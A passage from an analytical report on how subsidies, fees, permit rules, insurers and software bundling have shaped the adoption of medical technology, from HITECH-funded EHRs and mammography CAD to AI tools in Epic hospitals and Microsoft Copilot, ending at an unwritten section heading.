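HITECH offered up to $27 billion, with payments starting in 2011. To collect, a hospital had to own a certified EHR and show "meaningful use" of it, which included entering medication orders electronically for more than 30 percent of patients taking medication. *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014) describes how the government set the amount. Medicare started from $2 million, added $200 for each discharge from the 1,150th to the 23,000th in a year, and multiplied the total by Medicare patients' share of the hospital's bed days. Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, used nearly the same formula for hospitals where it covered at least a tenth of patients.

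A hospital with 10,000 discharges a year, 45 percent of its bed days from Medicare and 15 percent from Medicaid, would have collected 60 percent of a $3.77 million base amount, or about $2.3 million, in the first year. The payments would have fallen to 75, 50 and 25 percent of that first-year amount in the next three years, for a total of about $5.7 million. An EHR for an average hospital cost at least $10 million. Hospitals that already had an EHR could collect too, which greatly affected the program's cost.

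The penalties began in October 2014. Hospitals that did not meet the standard lost a quarter of the yearly increase in their Medicare rates, and the loss was due to grow to three quarters.

### Hospitals that could not collect

Only short-term acute care hospitals qualified for the bonuses, which left out psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, among others. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha used the excluded hospitals as a comparison group. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* gives their main figures, which use the ten-function definition of a basic EHR:

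| | Yearly gain, 2008–10 | Yearly gain, 2011–15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,268 eligible hospitals | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | 11.0 |
| 851 ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | 3.2 |

Subtracting one change from the other leaves 7.8 points a year (7.9 in the published analysis), which Adler-Milstein and Jha credit to HITECH. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that sped up both groups equally, such as better software.

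The method assumes that without HITECH, yearly gains in adoption would have grown by the same number of percentage points at eligible and ineligible hospitals. The S-curve that adoption usually follows gives a reason to doubt this. About 15 percent of eligible hospitals had a basic EHR in 2010, a level at which yearly gains normally start to grow without any help. Ineligible hospitals were adopting EHRs very slowly, so their yearly gains would have stayed small for longer.

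A rough check suggests this did not distort the result much. The national share rose from 9 percent in 2008 to 15 percent in 2010, a logistic growth rate of 0.29. At that rate it would have reached about 43 percent in 2015. Subtracting 7.9 points from each year's actual gain gives nearly the same 2015 share, 46 or 47 percent. Both calculations may understate the law's effect, because Congress passed it in February 2009 and some hospitals probably began buying before the money arrived.

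Adler-Milstein and Jha also acknowledged that the two groups treat different patients, and that they could not separate the effects of the payments from those of the rest of the law, such as its program for certifying EHR products. They suspected that many hospitals already planned to buy an EHR and the money "simply moved it up on the priority list", according to Healthcare Innovation's *What New Research Says About Which Federal Financial Incentives Produce Health System Change*. Adler-Milstein told Health Data Management that for-profit hospitals responded especially strongly (*HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*).

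### Hospitals that expected less money

Dranove and colleagues looked for the law's effect by comparing hospitals that were all eligible for payments but stood to receive very different amounts relative to their running costs. If the money mattered, adoption should have sped up more after 2008 at hospitals due larger payments. The researchers based each hospital's expected payment on its patients from 2006 to 2008, so that no hospital could raise its figure by changing whom it admitted after the law passed.

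The study covered 854 independent hospitals and excluded those in hospital systems, because a system's head office may decide for all its members. It counted a hospital as an adopter from the year the hospital signed a contract for either of two advanced functions, physicians' electronic notes or electronic ordering. Between 2006 and 2008, about 9.6 percent of the hospitals that had not yet adopted signed such a contract each year.

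An expected payment worth 1 percent of operating costs raised a hospital's yearly chance of signing by about 12 percent in relative terms. For the average hospital, the law raised the chance by about 70 percent, from 9.6 percent to roughly 16 percent, although the margin of error was wide and an increase of only 22 percent was also plausible. The link between the size of the expected payment and the chance of signing did not strengthen from 2006 to 2008 but was stronger in 2009 and 2010, as would be expected if the law was responsible.

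By 2011, 77 percent of these hospitals had signed. Dranove and colleagues estimated that without the payments, 67 percent would have signed by then and the share would have reached 77 percent in 2013, so the law sped up adoption by two years. The average adopter received $6.2 million, and the government paid 77 hospitals for every 10 that signed because of the payments. Each extra adoption therefore cost $6.2 million × 77/10, or about $48 million.

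The design can detect only effects that grew with the size of the payment. If the law also pushed every hospital equally, for instance by convincing managers that EHRs were now inevitable, the estimate would leave that effect out. If hospitals had kept signing at 9.6 percent a year, about 62 percent would have signed by 2011, five points below the 67 percent the model predicts without the payments. Better products or some of HITECH's own influence may explain the difference, so the ten-point estimate probably slightly understates the law's total effect.

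### Doctors' offices

*Influence of HITECH Subsidy Payments on the Rate of Adoption* (Ford, Mennemeyer and colleagues, 2014) reports that doctors who worked outside hospitals could collect HITECH subsidies for electronic health records (EHRs) of up to $44,000 from Medicare or $65,000 from Medicaid. Mennemeyer's team later fitted S-shaped curves to yearly survey data, from 2001 to 2013 for any EHR and from 2006 to 2013 for a basic one. They tested whether the money had lifted adoption above its earlier path in 2009 and 2010, when doctors were expecting payments, or from 2011 to 2013, when they were getting them.

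Adoption of any EHR may have been as much as 7 percentage points higher than expected, but the estimate was not statistically significant, and it shrank or turned negative when the researchers changed the model. They found no substantial effect on adoption of basic systems. Wyatt (2015), in *HITECH Act did not speed up electronic health record adoption as hoped*, quotes Mennemeyer's explanation that doctors mostly "mimic their peers' technology use or respond to mandates".

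The test was weak. It had no comparison group, so it estimated what would have happened without the subsidies by extrapolating from the doctors' own past, and many different curves can fit thirteen yearly data points. Mennemeyer's explanation also combines two very different causes. The imitation term in his equations covers any pressure that builds as adoption spreads, so doctors who bought an EHR to avoid a Medicare cut could look like doctors who copied their neighbors. The 2014 conference version, which covered primary care doctors, had concluded that the subsidies did encourage adoption, though unevenly. The effect on doctors seems to have been too small or too irregular for this method to detect.

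### Where the estimates part

| Study | Adopters | What counted as adoption | Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler-Milstein and Jha | 5,119 hospitals, 2008–15 | All ten basic functions in at least one unit | Hospitals that could not collect | 7.9 points a year |
| Dranove and colleagues | 854 independent hospitals, 2006–11 | A signed contract for one of two advanced functions | Hospitals due smaller payments | 10 points by 2011 |
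| Mennemeyer and colleagues | Doctors' offices, 2001–13 | Any EHR, or a basic one | The path before the law | At most 7 points, possibly none |

The two hospital studies disagree less than their estimates suggest. Over five years, 7.9 points a year adds up to almost 40 points, four times Dranove's ten. But the hospitals in Dranove's sample started at 48 percent under a loose definition, so they had less room to rise, and his data stop in 2011, the year the payments began. A hospital that signed in 2010 might also have needed several more years to get all ten basic functions working.

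Logistic growth rates, calculated with a ceiling of 100 percent, make the two studies comparable. Adler-Milstein and Jha's figures imply a rate of about 0.71 a year with the law and 0.32 without it, while Dranove's imply 0.43 and 0.26. The studies nearly agree on how fast hospitals would have adopted without the law, but differ on how much the law sped them up. Most of that gap probably comes from the dates covered and the definition of adoption, since the subsidy, which required working functions and was followed by a penalty, had its strongest effect after 2011.

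The cost per extra adoption depends just as much on how many adoptions are credited to the law. Hospitals had received $20.9 billion in HITECH payments by 2015. If HITECH accounted for 40 percentage points of adoption among 4,268 eligible hospitals, it led about 1,700 of them to adopt, at roughly $12 million each. That is a quarter of Dranove's $48 million, mostly because this calculation credits the law with more hospitals. The payment per hospital was similar.

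The gap between hospitals and doctors is more likely to be real. A 2017 Healthcare Innovation news report on Adler-Milstein and Jha's *Health Affairs* article gives two of their explanations. Hospitals, unlike small practices, have staff who can work through a complicated incentive program, and the EHR products for doctors' offices were less mature in 2009. Neither explanation can be tested cleanly because Mennemeyer used a different method.

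Without HITECH, the adoption rate would have been about 0.3 a year, which is the most useful figure for comparisons with AI. The law roughly doubled that rate for a few years.

### The mammogram software Medicare paid for

Computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, shows how a fee for each use can affect adoption. The Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, and three years later radiologists used it on fewer than 5 percent of screening mammograms.

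Medicare began paying extra for computer-aided detection (CAD) in 2001 and increased the payment in 2002, according to AJMC's *Computer Aided Mammograms Increase Medicare Cost Burden*. Citing a study led by Joshua Fenton, Nafziger reports in *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision* (2010) that by 2003 radiologists used CAD on about 27 percent of the screening mammograms Medicare covered. Vijay Rao's team counted billing codes in Medicare's national records and found that the share was 74 percent in 2008 (*How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?*, 2010).

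From March 2003 the fee was $19.13 per mammogram, with $15.82 for the equipment and $3.31 for the radiologist's work, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). Installing CAD could cost upward of $100,000, according to MD+DI's *Do Unproven CAD Tools Get the Benefit of Reimbursement?* (2010). At $15.82 per mammogram, a clinic would recover $100,000 after about 6,300 mammograms, or a little over a year at 20 a day on 250 working days. After that, most of the fee was profit, so a busy clinic had a good reason to buy CAD whether or not it believed the software found more cancers.

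CAD adoption jumped when the payments began and then slowed. Its growth rate was about 1.0 a year between 2001 and 2003 and about 0.4 over the next five years. The timing is hard to explain without the fee, but there is no comparison group to show how CAD would have spread otherwise, and clinics were also moving from film to digital mammograms in these years.

CAD did not make screening more accurate. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 radiologists at 66 facilities read 625,625 digital screening mammograms, about four fifths of them with CAD. They caught 85.3 percent of cancers with it and 87.3 percent without it, a difference within the margin of error. They found about 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way and cleared healthy women at almost the same rate. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways missed more cancers when they used CAD. Fenton's later work also linked CAD to more biopsies and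 more diagnoses of very early tumors that often never grow.

By then, CAD cost more than $400 million a year. Its adoption curve would mostly reflect Medicare's payments for it, even though the curve would look like one of the great successes of medical software.

### Permission to buy a scanner

Most American states once required a hospital to get a permit, known as a certificate of need, before it bought an expensive machine. *Cross Border Effects of State Health Technology Regulation* (Horwitz and Polsky, 2014) traces these laws to New York in 1964 and to federal statutes of 1972 and 1974 that pushed nearly every state to pass one. Regulators wanted to stop hospitals from buying duplicate equipment and passing on the cost. Congress repealed the 1974 law in 1986, and many states dropped some or all of their permits.

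In 2012, counties in states that required a permit for MRI had 11.7 freestanding MRI providers per million people, and counties in states that didn't had 11.4. This comparison could hide an effect of the permit rules, because states where scanners were plentiful may have had more reason to keep requiring permits.

Horwitz and Polsky therefore compared neighboring counties on either side of a state border. Counties in states that required permits had 6.4 fewer MRI providers per million people than the counties across the border in states that did not, after allowing for ordinary differences between the two groups of states. The gap was 11.3 where no large river ran along the border and close to zero where one did. Lenawee and Monroe counties in Michigan, which required permits, together had about 250,000 people and no freestanding MRI provider. Lucas County, just over the border in Ohio, had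 14 for 440,000 people.

Most of the gap came from extra scanners on the unregulated side. Providers had moved to where they needed no permit, and patients drove to them. We therefore can't use the 6.4 figure to estimate how many scanners a nationwide permit requirement would prevent.

Stratmann and Baker (2016), in *Are Certificate-of-Need Laws Barriers to Entry?*, found that in 2013 Medicare patients in permit states had fewer scans outside hospitals but no fewer inside them. An application cost a hospital about $32,000 on average, which is small next to the price of an MRI scanner but harder for an independent clinic to bear. The study compares states, so it has the weakness Horwitz and Polsky set out to avoid, but its results are consistent with theirs.

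Both describe where scanners stood decades after MRI arrived, so they come closer to measuring how far adoption could go than how fast it happened. The evidence on speed is mainly the judgment of researchers in the 1980s, who blamed permits and Medicare's fixed payment per stay for MRI's slow start. A permit rule can also speed up buying before the rule takes effect, as may have happened with CT in 1975.

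### Insurers that limit spending

Private insurers can slow the spread of a technology without banning it. Health maintenance organizations (HMOs) hold down costs by steering patients to chosen doctors and hospitals, requiring approval for some services and bargaining over prices. In *Managed Care and Technology Adoption in Health Care*, Laurence Baker (2000) found that MRI spread into hospitals more slowly between 1983 and 1993 where HMOs had a larger market share.

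AuntMinnie's *HMOs with greatest market share adopt MR technology at slower rate* gives figures from his later work with Scott Atlas. In 1993, hospitals had 0.54 MRI magnets per 100,000 people in areas where HMOs covered less than 10 percent of the market, compared with 0.21 where HMOs covered more than 25 percent. By 1999 the figures were 1.18 and 0.62. The high-HMO areas were then about five years behind, at roughly the level the low-HMO areas had passed in 1994. Only 20 markets were in the high-HMO group, and cities where HMOs did well may have differed in other ways.

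Managed care did not slow the spread of medical technology in general. *Has Managed Care Affected the Availability of Medical Technology?* (Spetz and Baker, 1999) tracked an index of the technologies available in hospitals, with more weight on the rarer ones, in 261 metropolitan areas from 1983 to 1993. The index rose about as fast where HMOs were strong as elsewhere. The results varied by technology, however. Areas with many HMO members had more open heart surgery and fewer hospital units for diagnostic scans with radioactive tracers, and there was no relationship for neonatal intensive care. An estimate of HMOs' effect on MRI is therefore a poor guide to their effect on other technologies.

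### Paying for AI

No federal program pays hospitals to install AI as HITECH paid them to install EHRs, and Medicare doesn't cut payment rates for hospitals that don't use it. The fair benchmark is therefore the rate of EHR adoption without the law, about 0.3 a year. Predictive AI in the EHR spread at close to that rate, 0.23, from 2023 to 2024. Generative AI in the EHR spread at about 1.2 from 2024 to 2025, four times the benchmark, though that is only one year of data.

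AI did benefit indirectly from public money. The generative tools in those figures run inside EHRs, which the government spent $20.9 billion helping hospitals acquire. A hospital without an EHR would have to buy one before adding a tool that drafts notes in it.

Per-use fees explain little of the growth so far. Ambient documentation reached most hospitals without a fee of its own, while privately insured patients rarely received the AI services that have billing codes. The difference may depend on who benefits. A hospital that gives its doctors an AI scribe benefits from any time they save. When software catches a disease earlier, much of the saving goes to the patient's insurer. Dranove and colleagues give the same reason why hospitals might underinvest in EHRs. A fee is most likely to affect adoption of software that detects disease earlier.

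Since 2021, doctors have had a permanent billing code for software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading them. Medicare pays hospitals a fixed amount per inpatient stay, so the hospital normally bears the cost of an AI tool used on inpatients. Medicare can temporarily add to this payment for a new technology, and in the fall of 2020 it began paying up to $1,040 extra per case for stroke-detection software from Viz.ai.

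CAD's history suggests that a temporary code with no set price probably changes little, while a fee that pays back the purchase within a year or two could move adoption from a few percent to a quarter in about two years. A forecaster should treat such a fee as a break in the curve, because the early trend before the fee is almost no help in predicting adoption after it.

### Permission to use AI

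Permission can matter more than money where the law reserves a task for licensed people. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a state-approved trial that began on October 5, 2026. An AI from Nolla Health can prescribe for new acne patients without a doctor's visit, from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

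Under these rules, the pace of adoption depends on how many patients the AI has treated, because each stage opens after a set number. The AI saves doctors little time over the first 100 patients, so early demand may understate later demand. A plot of AI prescribing is best started at the date of permission, because the share was zero by law before then.

The European Union, by contrast, has postponed the duties its AI Act will impose on makers and users of high-risk systems, broadly those whose errors could harm people's safety or rights. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the start dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

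The delay could speed up or slow down adoption. Institutions avoid compliance costs for longer, and some may hurry to install systems before the duties start. Others may wait to see what the rules will require, since a hospital that buys now could have to replace the system later. Nobody has data yet on which effect is larger.

Researchers could measure how the European duties affect adoption by comparing high-risk uses of AI with other uses in the same institutions, before and after the duties begin, much as Adler-Milstein and Jha compared eligible and ineligible hospitals in their HITECH study. They would need to define adoption the same way throughout and have data from well before December 2027, because institutions will respond to the deadline before it arrives.

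## Software vendors and bundled AI

A hospital that buys an AI tool from a new supplier has to choose among competing products, negotiate a contract, check that the supplier will protect patients' data, and connect the tool to its EHR. It does most of this work before it knows whether the tool is any good. If its EHR supplier adds a similar tool in a software update, the contract, security approval and data connection are mostly in place, and the hospital only has to decide whether to switch the tool on. Like the falling price of the reaper in Paul David's account, bundling reduces the benefit a tool must offer to be worth adopting, so institutions that would have waited adopt sooner.

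The main American example is Epic Systems, which leads the market for hospital EHRs. In *Damn it, they're good*, Wachter describes some less obvious advantages beyond the easy connection. Hospitals already trust Epic, expect it to be in business in five years, and can skip dozens of sales pitches. Epic also sells some AI tools in a bundle for one price. One administrator told Wachter that their health system would take a "B" tool from Epic over an "A-" tool from an outsider. Wachter heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, and advises three companies that may compete with Epic.

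Surveys of hospital executives find the same preference. OR Manager (2025) reports that more than 70 percent of 233 health systems preferred to get AI from vendors they already used. Redesign Health's *The Epic Effect* surveyed 112 executives at systems that run Epic, and 71 percent called their organization "Epic-first" while none preferred outside vendors by default (MedCity News, 2026). But adoption figures are a better test than stated preferences.

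### Hospitals on Epic and on other systems

In the AHA IT survey, hospitals that run Epic use AI much more often than hospitals on other EHRs. Chang and colleagues report this for predictive AI. Everson and colleagues report it for generative AI, and their figures for four other groups of vendors average about 13 percent.

| AI integrated with the EHR | Year | Hospitals on Epic | Hospitals on other EHRs |
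|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI | 2023 | 87% | 48% |
| Predictive AI | 2024 | 90% | 50% |
| Generative AI | 2024 | 49% | about 13% |

Hospitals using Epic were far ahead of others in adopting predictive AI, but the gap barely changed between the two years. About four in five of the hospitals without predictive AI in 2024 used other vendors' EHRs, so further growth depends mostly on what those vendors offer or on hospitals switching to Epic.

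Richwine and colleagues compared hospitals' use of AI in 2025, adjusting for size, ownership, system membership, location, finances and a few other characteristics. Hospitals using Epic were 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI and 20 points more likely to use generative AI. Even if Epic caused the whole difference, most of the adoption of generative AI would have happened without it. Epic supplies about half of hospitals, so the national share using generative AI would have been roughly 66 percent instead of 77.

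Hospitals that used AI from their EHR vendor also reported 2.48 more uses of AI, out of 16, than AI-using hospitals that did not. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A hospital with many tools is more likely to have at least one from any given source. If each tool had a one-in-three chance of coming from the EHR vendor, 56 percent of hospitals with two tools would have a vendor tool, and so would 97 percent of hospitals with nine. The same regression links third-party AI to 1.24 more uses and self-developed AI to 1.72 more, as this arithmetic would predict. The vendor figure is the largest of the three, which leaves some room for a real effect. Running Epic was separately associated with 2.04 more uses. (The paper's discussion gives 1.61, but in its results that number belongs to system membership.)

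### Who buys Epic

Epic's customers might have adopted AI early whatever software they ran. *A problem of Epic proportion* (Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic supplies 42.3 percent of acute care hospitals but 54.9 percent of their beds, so its average customer has about 1.7 times as many beds as the average hospital without Epic. About 60 percent of teaching hospitals use it. A large EHR installation can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so Epic's buyers also tend to be richer.

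In 2024, 76 percent of hospitals on Epic used generative AI in their electronic health record systems or planned to within a year, compared with 38 percent of hospitals on Oracle, a gap of 37.5 points. After Everson and colleagues adjusted for hospital characteristics and experience with predictive AI, the gap was 21.9 points. Nobody measured the quality of each hospital's IT department or its managers' enthusiasm for new technology. If those differences accounted for as much of the gap as the measured ones, only about 6 points would remain.

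The adjustment could also have removed too much. Everson's team controlled for whether a hospital already used predictive AI and whether it came from the EHR vendor. Epic may have led hospitals to do both, so controlling for them would hide any influence it had that way. This probably explains why the same study found a small gap between Epic and Oracle hospitals but a large one between hospitals with different sources of predictive AI. Among hospitals that had adopted generative AI or planned to within a year, Epic hospitals were only 3.5 points more likely than Oracle hospitals to have adopted already, a difference within the margin of error. Hospitals that used their EHR vendor's predictive AI were 22.4 points more likely to have adopted already than hospitals whose models came only from elsewhere.

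The surveys also compare different hospitals at one time rather than following the same hospital before and after it gets Epic, so they can't rule out that hospitals choose Epic because they want its AI. Epic gained 176 hospitals in 2024 and won nearly 70 percent of the year's hospital EHR decisions.

Oracle and Meditech also sell AI inside their electronic health record systems, so comparing Epic with them measures Epic's advantage in getting customers to adopt AI, not the effect of bundling. If bundling speeds adoption at every vendor, the comparison understates the total effect.

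Epic hospitals may be overrepresented in the survey data, which would make the national adoption figures too high as well. After weighting, 53 percent of hospitals in the 2025 AHA survey ran Epic, compared with 42 percent in market data. The two counts may cover somewhat different sets of hospitals, but Epic hospitals may also respond more often, and the survey weights don't adjust for EHR vendor. If the true share is 42 percent, the 2024 figure for predictive AI would fall from 71 percent to about 67 percent, and the figure for generative AI from 31.5 percent to about 28 percent.

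### Third-party tools

Epic's lead has not kept hospitals from using other suppliers. Among hospitals that used generative AI in 2025, 85 percent had tools from third-party developers and 61 percent had tools from their EHR vendor, so at least 46 percent had both. Epic hospitals were 42 percentage points more likely than others to use their own vendor's generative AI, but no less likely to use third-party tools. If Epic's tools had been replacing outside products, Epic hospitals should have been less likely to use those products.

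Where hospitals got their AI varied with the task. Of the hospitals that used AI to draft messages to patients, 77 percent relied solely on their EHR vendor, as did 67 percent of those that used it for discharge summaries. Both tasks depend on the patient's record. Of the hospitals with chatbots that talk to patients, 83 percent relied solely on other sources, as did 73 percent of those that used AI to help with medical images. Predictive AI, which needs well-organized data from the record, came from the EHR vendor more often than generative AI did.

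But third-party tools can still depend on Epic. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Yang and Graetz, 2026) found that 62.6 percent of 2,784 hospitals on Epic in June 2025 had adopted ambient documentation. All the tools in the study were outside products listed in Epic's marketplace, and three of them (DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor) made up more than 80 percent of installations. Epic had partnered with the makers of DAX Copilot and Abridge, and had invested in Abridge. Hospitals that bought these two tools were buying from another company, but through a connection that Epic had approved.

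The 62.6 percent is lower than the 73 percent of all hospitals that reported ambient documentation in the AHA survey, even though Epic hospitals generally use more AI. The two studies are hard to compare because they counted differently. Yang and Graetz started from every hospital enrolled in Medicare, which would include specialized hospitals that the AHA figures leave out, and they missed any tool bought outside the marketplace. But they also counted tools still being installed and credited every hospital in a health system with the system's purchase, which raises their figure.

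Hospitals with access to the same marketplace adopted ambient documentation at different rates. After adjustment, 70 percent of nonprofit Epic hospitals had adopted it, compared with 29 percent of for-profit ones. Bundling may remove some obstacles, but adoption still depends on whether the owner wants the tool.

The market has changed since the AHA survey behind the 85 percent figure closed in October 2025. Epic released its own scribe, AI Charting, on February 4, 2026. In Axios' *Health tech startups grapple with EHRs' embrace of AI* (2026), Nebraska Medicine's Michael Hasselberg says many health systems are trimming their outside vendors. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that Epic began letting its AI agents work inside other companies' applications in October 2026. That could make outside products easier to keep, but it could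 also make Epic's agents the usual way for clinicians to reach them. The 2026 AHA results should show whether the third-party share has held up.

### When a vendor slows adoption

An institution that prefers its existing vendor may wait for it to release an AI tool. Epic usually announces AI tools 6 to 12 months before they are ready, and Wachter argues that this leads much of the market to put off buying. Epic announced its AI scribe in August 2025, about six months before releasing it, so a hospital that decided to wait would have counted as a non-user in the 2025 survey.

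Fierce Healthcare's *Reliance on EHR vendors' tech roadmap slows down AI progress* describes a survey in which 74 percent of more than 60 health system technology leaders called reliance on their EHR vendor an obstacle to their AI plans. Qventus, the AI company that ran the survey, has an interest in that answer. Most of the 233 systems in the OR Manager report said they would not necessarily wait for their EHR vendor, so the delay probably affects a minority of systems.

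A vendor can also release AI features faster than its customers adopt them. In Becker's Hospital Review's *A ‘blistering’ pace*, Ohio State's hospital technology chief called the pace of Epic's releases "blistering" and wondered how hospitals could adopt more quickly. Becker's *The AI pilot era is over for health systems* reports that Parkview Health in Indiana switched on 18 of Epic's generative AI features for all its providers at once in October 2025. Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, held off on 50 Epic AI features and planned to introduce them gradually (Diaz, 2026, *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*). Epic says that 85 percent of its customers are live with its generative AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*, but that count can include customers using one feature as well as those using dozens.

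### Adoption before evaluation

A switched-on feature can also skip the local testing that a new purchase might have prompted. Everson and colleagues asked hospitals whether they checked most or all of their predictive models for accuracy, checked them for bias, and monitored them after installation. Some hospitals with weaker evaluation did adopt generative AI earlier, but the relationship isn't a straight line:

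| Checks done on most or all predictive models | Used generative AI in 2024 | Planned to within a year | Later, never or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Two | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| All three | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Hospitals that did all three checks were as likely as those that did one to be using generative AI or about to start, but more of them were still planning. After adjustment, they were 12 percentage points less likely than hospitals that did one check to have already adopted it. Hospitals that did no checks were the slowest to adopt, presumably because many of them lacked the staff for either the checks or the adoption. Only a tenth of the hospitals using predictive AI did one check, so the 61 percent figure for that group is the least certain in the table.

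Everson and colleagues suggest that a hospital's EHR vendor and its money to buy tools may drive adoption more than its ability to test them. The data are consistent with this but don't prove it. Hospitals that adopt tools without testing them risk using ones that work poorly. Epic released a model for predicting sepsis in 2017, and researchers at the University of Michigan later found that it performed poorly and raised many false alarms. Wachter cites a recent review of Epic's decision-support tools in which none scored above 0.79 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. As with computer-aided detection on mammograms, rapid adoption is not evidence that a tool works.

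### Office software

Microsoft offers the largest example outside medicine. It has added AI to Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel and Outlook. Copilot Chat is available to subscribers, while the fuller Microsoft 365 Copilot costs extra, at a list price of $30 per user per month. *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) reports that the paid version had 15 million seats in January 2026 among 450 million commercial subscribers. That is 3.3 percent, according to *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026).

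The number of seats then grew quickly, to 20 million in April, according to UC Today. UC Today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats* reports that it passed 30 million in the results for the quarter that ended in June. If the number of subscribers stayed at about 450 million, the share with a seat doubled to 6.7 percent in half a year. Discounts may have helped, since many customers were paying 20 to 40 percent below list price, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

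A paid seat gives someone the right to use the software, whether or not they use it. Microsoft also says that use is growing, but its claims lack a baseline, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cloud Revenues Reach $54.5 Billion in FY26 Q3* (2026). Many of the Copilot events in Microsoft's logs are automatic, such as when Word generates a summary of a document, so a count of events would overstate deliberate use.

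Surveys of workers are the best independent check, although they cover all generative AI, not just Copilot. In November 2025, 41 percent of US workers used generative AI for their job. That is roughly 65 million people, more than four times the number of paid Copilot seats worldwide two months later, so most of them must have been using something else, such as a free chatbot or Copilot Chat.

With Microsoft's paid Copilot, bundling seems to have removed the need for a new supplier, a security review and a data connection, but customers still had to pay extra, and 97 percent of subscribers had not bought it by January 2026. The version included with subscriptions is closer to pure bundling, but Microsoft's seat count excludes its users. Bundled features also make adoption harder to count. A firm whose word processor summarizes documents automatically is using AI in some sense, but the person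 who fills in its Census form may reasonably answer that it does not.

### Isolating the effect of bundling

The cleanest evidence would come from a feature that reaches some customers before others for reasons unrelated to how much they want it. Researchers could then compare the two groups the way Adler-Milstein and Jha did in their HITECH study.

Epic has staggered its releases, but not in a way that makes early and late recipients easy to compare. In 2023, UNC Health, UC San Diego Health, the University of Wisconsin and Stanford got its generative AI first, and other systems followed in a later phase. UNC Health (2023) attributed its early place to its strong IT and existing use of AI, which a study would need to hold constant. UNC began with five to ten physicians. AI Charting was live at seven or more organizations at its release, with others due in the following weeks, according to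 TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live*. Seven organizations are too few for a reliable comparison, and a gap of a few weeks is too short for a yearly survey to detect.

A better study would use release dates set at random or by something like the software upgrade schedule, and it would count every scribe a hospital uses, not just the vendor's. Suppose 60 percent of hospitals in both the early and late release groups had a scribe before the release, and six months later 74 percent of the early group and 68 percent of the late group had one. Bundling would have raised adoption by 6 percentage points. If 30 percent of the early group had switched on the vendor's scribe, a study that counted only that product would report an effect of 30 points, mostly from hospitals that had dropped another scribe or would have bought one anyway.

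If hospitals stop buying scribes when a vendor announces its own, adoption will dip before the release and rebound after it, and the rebound will look like an effect of bundling. The baseline for AI Charting would therefore have to come from before its announcement in August 2025.

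## Costs, staff and the redesign of work

A hospital that gets an AI tool from its existing software vendor skips much of the work of buying it, but it still has to train staff, check the tool's output and change daily routines. The price of the AI model can be a small part of the total cost.

### The price of the model and the cost of the project

The price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Roodman and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, compared the lowest price of reaching a given score at different dates on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on an exam of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna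 did as well for 0.04 cents a question. They estimate that the price of computing power has fallen only a sixth as fast.

The price of a given score falls by about 66 percent a quarter when a model first reaches it, but by only 32 percent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, two years later. A tool that relies on abilities models have had for years will therefore get cheaper more slowly than the 13-fold average.

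Cheaper performance does not guarantee a smaller bill either. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose as models grew larger and did more reasoning. A company's costs can also stay flat or rise if it moves to better models or gives them longer tasks. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, about 20 percent of respondents said operating costs had constrained their use of AI (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026), and 28 percent said AI took more than a tenth of their technology budget (Fortune, 2026).

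Dranove and colleagues put the cost of an advanced EHR at $10 million or more per hospital, a rough figure based on conversations with hospital technology chiefs and consultants rather than on hospital accounts. *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* (Friebel, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that AI costs a hospital $2.5 million to $5 million up front and takes 18 to 24 months to produce a positive return. The up-front cost is a quarter to a half of the EHR figure, before adjusting for inflation.

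Suppose charges for the model make up 10 percent of a project's cost, and connecting it to other software, training staff and checking results make up the rest. A 13-fold cut in the model's price would reduce the total by about 9 percent. A second 13-fold cut would save less than 1 percent more.

Paul David's formula for the reaper gives a rough test of whether the price of the model sets the pace of adoption. It multiplies γ, which measures how alike adopters are in size, by the rate at which the break-even size falls. A 13-fold yearly price cut is a rate of about 2.6 (the natural logarithm of 13). If the break-even size fell that fast and γ were 2, as in the earlier example, the adoption rate would be about 5, and adoption would go from 12 to 88 percent in about nine months. US businesses have adopted AI at a rate of about 0.5.

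To match that slower pace, γ would have to be about 0.2. A firm near the top of the size range would then have to be hundreds of millions of times as large as one near the bottom, which is impossible. Either the full cost of using AI is falling much more slowly than the price of the model, or something other than cost, such as not knowing what AI can do, is holding firms back.

### A fund for chest-imaging AI in England

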